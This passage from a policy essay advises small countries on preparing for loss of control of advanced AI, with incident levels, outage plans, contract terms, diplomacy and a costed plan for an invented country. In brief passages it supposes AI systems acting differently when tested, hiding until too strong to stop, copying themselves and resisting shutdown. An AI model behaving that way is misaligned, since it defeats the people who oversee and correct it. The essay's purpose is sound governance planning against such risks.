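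The partner sees only the models that developers choose or are legally required to show it, and some models may behave differently when tested. Officials should therefore treat a bad result as a warning, but take only limited reassurance from a good one.

### Incident reporting and an escalation path

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish degrees of loss of control. A government can sort incidents in a similar way, so that the level decides who must hear about an incident and who takes charge. Three levels would be enough for a small country:

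- **Level 1:** One organisation has a problem that it can contain. It tells the national cyber centre within a day.
- **Level 2:** An essential service fails, or the same AI system causes trouble in several organisations. The cyber centre tells the responsible minister within an hour.
- **Level 3:** Neither the operator nor the developer can stop the system. The minister calls the emergency committee and contacts partner countries at once.

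A hospital may not know whether its attacker is a person or an AI agent. Reporting rules should therefore depend on the damage and on whether anyone can stop it, because staff who first had to prove that AI was involved would report too late. People also need to know that they won't be punished for a false alarm raised in good faith.

Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. In each case, governments and companies built their response networks during the crisis. A small country can build its network earlier, with some phone calls and a yearly drill. But the network does little good if a foreign developer keeps quiet about an incident or hasn't noticed it, unless a law like the one Australia is planning makes the developer look for incidents and report them.

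### A plan for severe disruption

The most expensive item is a plan for keeping people alive if an AI system knocks out power, health care, payments or communications. The grid company needs staff who can run substations by hand and restart the grid after a total blackout. Hospitals need printed medication lists and some practice with paper records. Shops need a way to take cash or offline card payments so people can buy food. Emergency services need radios that work without the mobile network.

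Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a much more extreme case. If an uncontrollable AI were spreading, governments might have to shut down the internet and much of the world's computing for a long time. They recommend preparing with analogue backups and isolated computers, but regard a shutdown as a last resort, since such a system might hide until it was too strong to stop. A small country can't fully rehearse losing the internet, but it can practise going without it for a day in a few places, which would also be useful after a solar storm.

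Two officials can write the plan, but power companies and hospitals have to buy equipment and train people. The plan also goes out of date quickly as staff leave and companies scrap old machines.

To find the weakest points, a government could use the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) developed it because tests of an AI model show what the model can do but not how well a particular society would withstand it. They sort the evidence into three groups, which an official could apply to payments like this:

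- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm. What share of shops accept only cards?
- **Coping capacity** covers the resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock. For how many days could the banks supply enough cash?
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies that reduce the risk or the damage over the longer term. Does the law require banks to keep a second way to pay?

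Gandhi and colleagues developed possible indicators of a country's resilience to two kinds of threat, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons. They tested the indicators on Australia using public data and found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. They didn't calculate a score because the trial was exploratory. They also couldn't easily tell whether Australia is resilient enough, since nobody has defined the level a country needs, and many of their sources were international rankings, which compare Australia with other countries but don't measure whether it is safe. They considered covering loss of control too, but decided that the necessary definitions weren't ready.

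The framework is therefore useful for planning against disruption, but it can't show whether a country is ready for an existential risk. A small country may at least find the data easier to collect. For example, one suggested measure of the number of cybersecurity professionals is how many people in the country use GitHub, a website for sharing code, but an official in a country of two million could get a better figure by calling the main employers.

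### Conditions on purchasing and data centres

Other small countries could use the same contract terms as those proposed for Trinidad and Tobago, which cover incident reports, records and the power to suspend agents. Ministries should also ask for notice before a supplier adds an agent to existing software. Someone in the finance ministry has to write standard clauses and check that other ministries use them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre has published its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) for public bodies that deploy AI, and will use it to revise its guidance for them. Another small country could adapt that work. Because the largest suppliers may refuse these contract terms, ministries also need to know which services they could run without those suppliers.

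Approval of new data centres gives some small countries a power they otherwise lack. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all for containing AI's computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. A country that hosts a large data centre could help contain the computing power. As a condition of approval, it could require strong protection against model theft, a contact who answers at any hour, and the ability to disconnect one customer quickly on a lawful order.

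Existing infrastructure laws may not cover all AI data centres. The Strategist pointed out in 2025 that Australia's critical infrastructure law covered AI facilities only if they served the government or other critical infrastructure, and proposed extending it to all of them. A small country should set a size threshold so that the rule doesn't apply to ordinary company server rooms. Developers may respond by building elsewhere, and data centre operators often can't see what their customers are running. A country can postpone this measure if nobody plans to build a large data centre there.

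### A diplomatic position

The government can state in its strategy which international measures it supports, such as independent evaluation, shared incident reports, and limits on systems that nobody can control. Diplomats then don't have to ask for instructions before every meeting. The next AI summits are in Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute notes in an article for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, so there is time to prepare.

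Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that if the AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, which is that middle powers are stronger when they work together. One diplomat with a clear brief can do a lot of this work. The approach fails if the United States and China never join, and a small country might not know for years whether they will.

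### Posts and review dates

This work depends on a few people whose jobs include it. AI companies pay far more than governments, so a small country should expect to lose its specialists and have them write down their contacts and procedures. Secondments to a partner institute help with recruitment because they offer experience that few other jobs do.

AI will change a lot during the life of a strategy, so the government should list events that would require it to revisit existential risk. Frontier developers already make similar "if-then" commitments to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Governments and companies can argue at length over whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so the strategy should name the person who decides. It should also set a yearly review in case none of the listed events happens.

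### An example for a country of two million

Talvia is an invented country of two million people outside the EU. It has a cyber centre staffed around the clock, a civil protection agency and one large data centre. The government funds five posts for severe AI risks: a head of office, an emergency planner, an incident officer, a technical specialist, and one person who handles contracts and diplomacy. At €90,000 each, the posts cost €450,000 a year. Travel and exercises cost another €150,000, for a total of €600,000, or 30 cents per resident. The page on existential risk in Talvia's AI strategy could read as follows.

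> *Severe risks from advanced AI*
>
> People could lose control of advanced AI and never regain it, which in the worst case would end in human extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and the government has no figure that it trusts, but it considers the possibility serious enough to act on. Talvia cannot prevent such a catastrophe alone, and no national plan would help after extinction, so the government will work with other countries on prevention and prepare at home for AI disasters that people would survive. The prime minister is responsible for this work, and an AI Risk Office with five staff and €600,000 a year will carry it out. Every ministry must answer the office's questions within ten working days. In the first year, the government will open a 24-hour line for reports of AI incidents and give the number to every frontier developer. It will rehearse for an emergency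 by running one hospital and one town's shops without networks for a day. It will also add an AI emergency to the national risk assessment, set security conditions for large data centres, and require suppliers of essential public services to report AI incidents and let officials suspend their systems. Internationally, it will seek an agreement with a foreign institute that tests frontier models, and support independent testing and shared incident reports in talks with other countries. The prime minister will report to parliament every December. The head of the AI Risk Office must also call a review within 60 days if an AI system stays outside its developer's control for more than a day, a partner institute finds that a model can copy itself and resist shutdown, an AI failure interrupts an essential service in Talvia, or Talvia loses access to a model that an essential service uses. If the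 government cuts the office's budget, it will tell parliament which of these tasks it has stopped.

The government would keep a more detailed table for its own use and for parliament.

| Measure | Owner | First-year task | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the risk | Head of office | Check it against the latest scientific reports | Two outside scientists, one of them a sceptic, find no factual errors |
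| Responsible minister | Prime minister | Sign an order that names a deputy | An unannounced call at 3 a.m. reaches someone with authority within 15 minutes |
| Risk assessment entry | Civil protection agency | Describe one sudden emergency and one slow decline | At least one ministry changes a plan because of it |
| Independent evaluations | Technical specialist | Sign an agreement and spend three months at the partner institute | Ministers get a plain explanation within a week of each new result |
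| Incident reporting | Incident officer, at the cyber centre | Open the line and write the three-level path | In a drill, a hospital's report reaches the prime minister within two hours |
| Disruption plan | Emergency planner | Run one hospital and one town's shops for a day without networks | Urgent care and food sales continue, and the operators fix the faults within six months |
| Purchasing | Finance ministry | Put standard clauses in new contracts | Officials can list the AI in every essential service and suspend one system in a test |
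| Data centres | Energy ministry | Set a size threshold and security conditions | The operator disconnects a test customer within an hour |
| Diplomacy | Foreign ministry | Join an international pilot for sharing incident reports | Talvia receives a report that it would otherwise have missed |
| Posts | Head of office | Fill all five and write down every procedure | A colleague can run the incident line when the officer is away |
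| Reviews | Prime minister | Report to parliament in December | The report lists the tasks that the government missed |

The prime minister's order and the incident line come first, because Talvia can set up both within a month using people it already employs. The list of AI in essential services comes next, because nobody can plan for the loss of a system they don't know is in use. The hospital and payment exercise should come before the civil protection agency writes its entry, so that the entry reflects what went wrong. The data-centre conditions can wait until the end of the year unless somebody applies to build a second data centre.

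Now suppose the finance ministry funds only one post. That official has about 220 working days a year and could spend 70 on the disruption exercise, 50 on incidents, 30 on reading research and briefing ministers, 30 on diplomacy, 25 on contracts and 15 on the yearly review. Talvia would drop the secondment and rely on published test results. It would also drop the data-centre conditions, and the civil protection agency would add a paragraph to its existing entry on cyberattacks instead of writing a new entry.

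This order puts Talvia's own residents first. A government that cared mainly about preventing extinction would send its one official to the foreign ministry. Its residents would then be less prepared for ordinary failures, and the government would probably never know whether the diplomacy had worked.

If there is no money for even one post, Talvia should delete the list of tasks and state that nobody in the government is working on existential risk from AI. Parliament is more likely to object to that statement than to a page of promises that nobody has time to keep.
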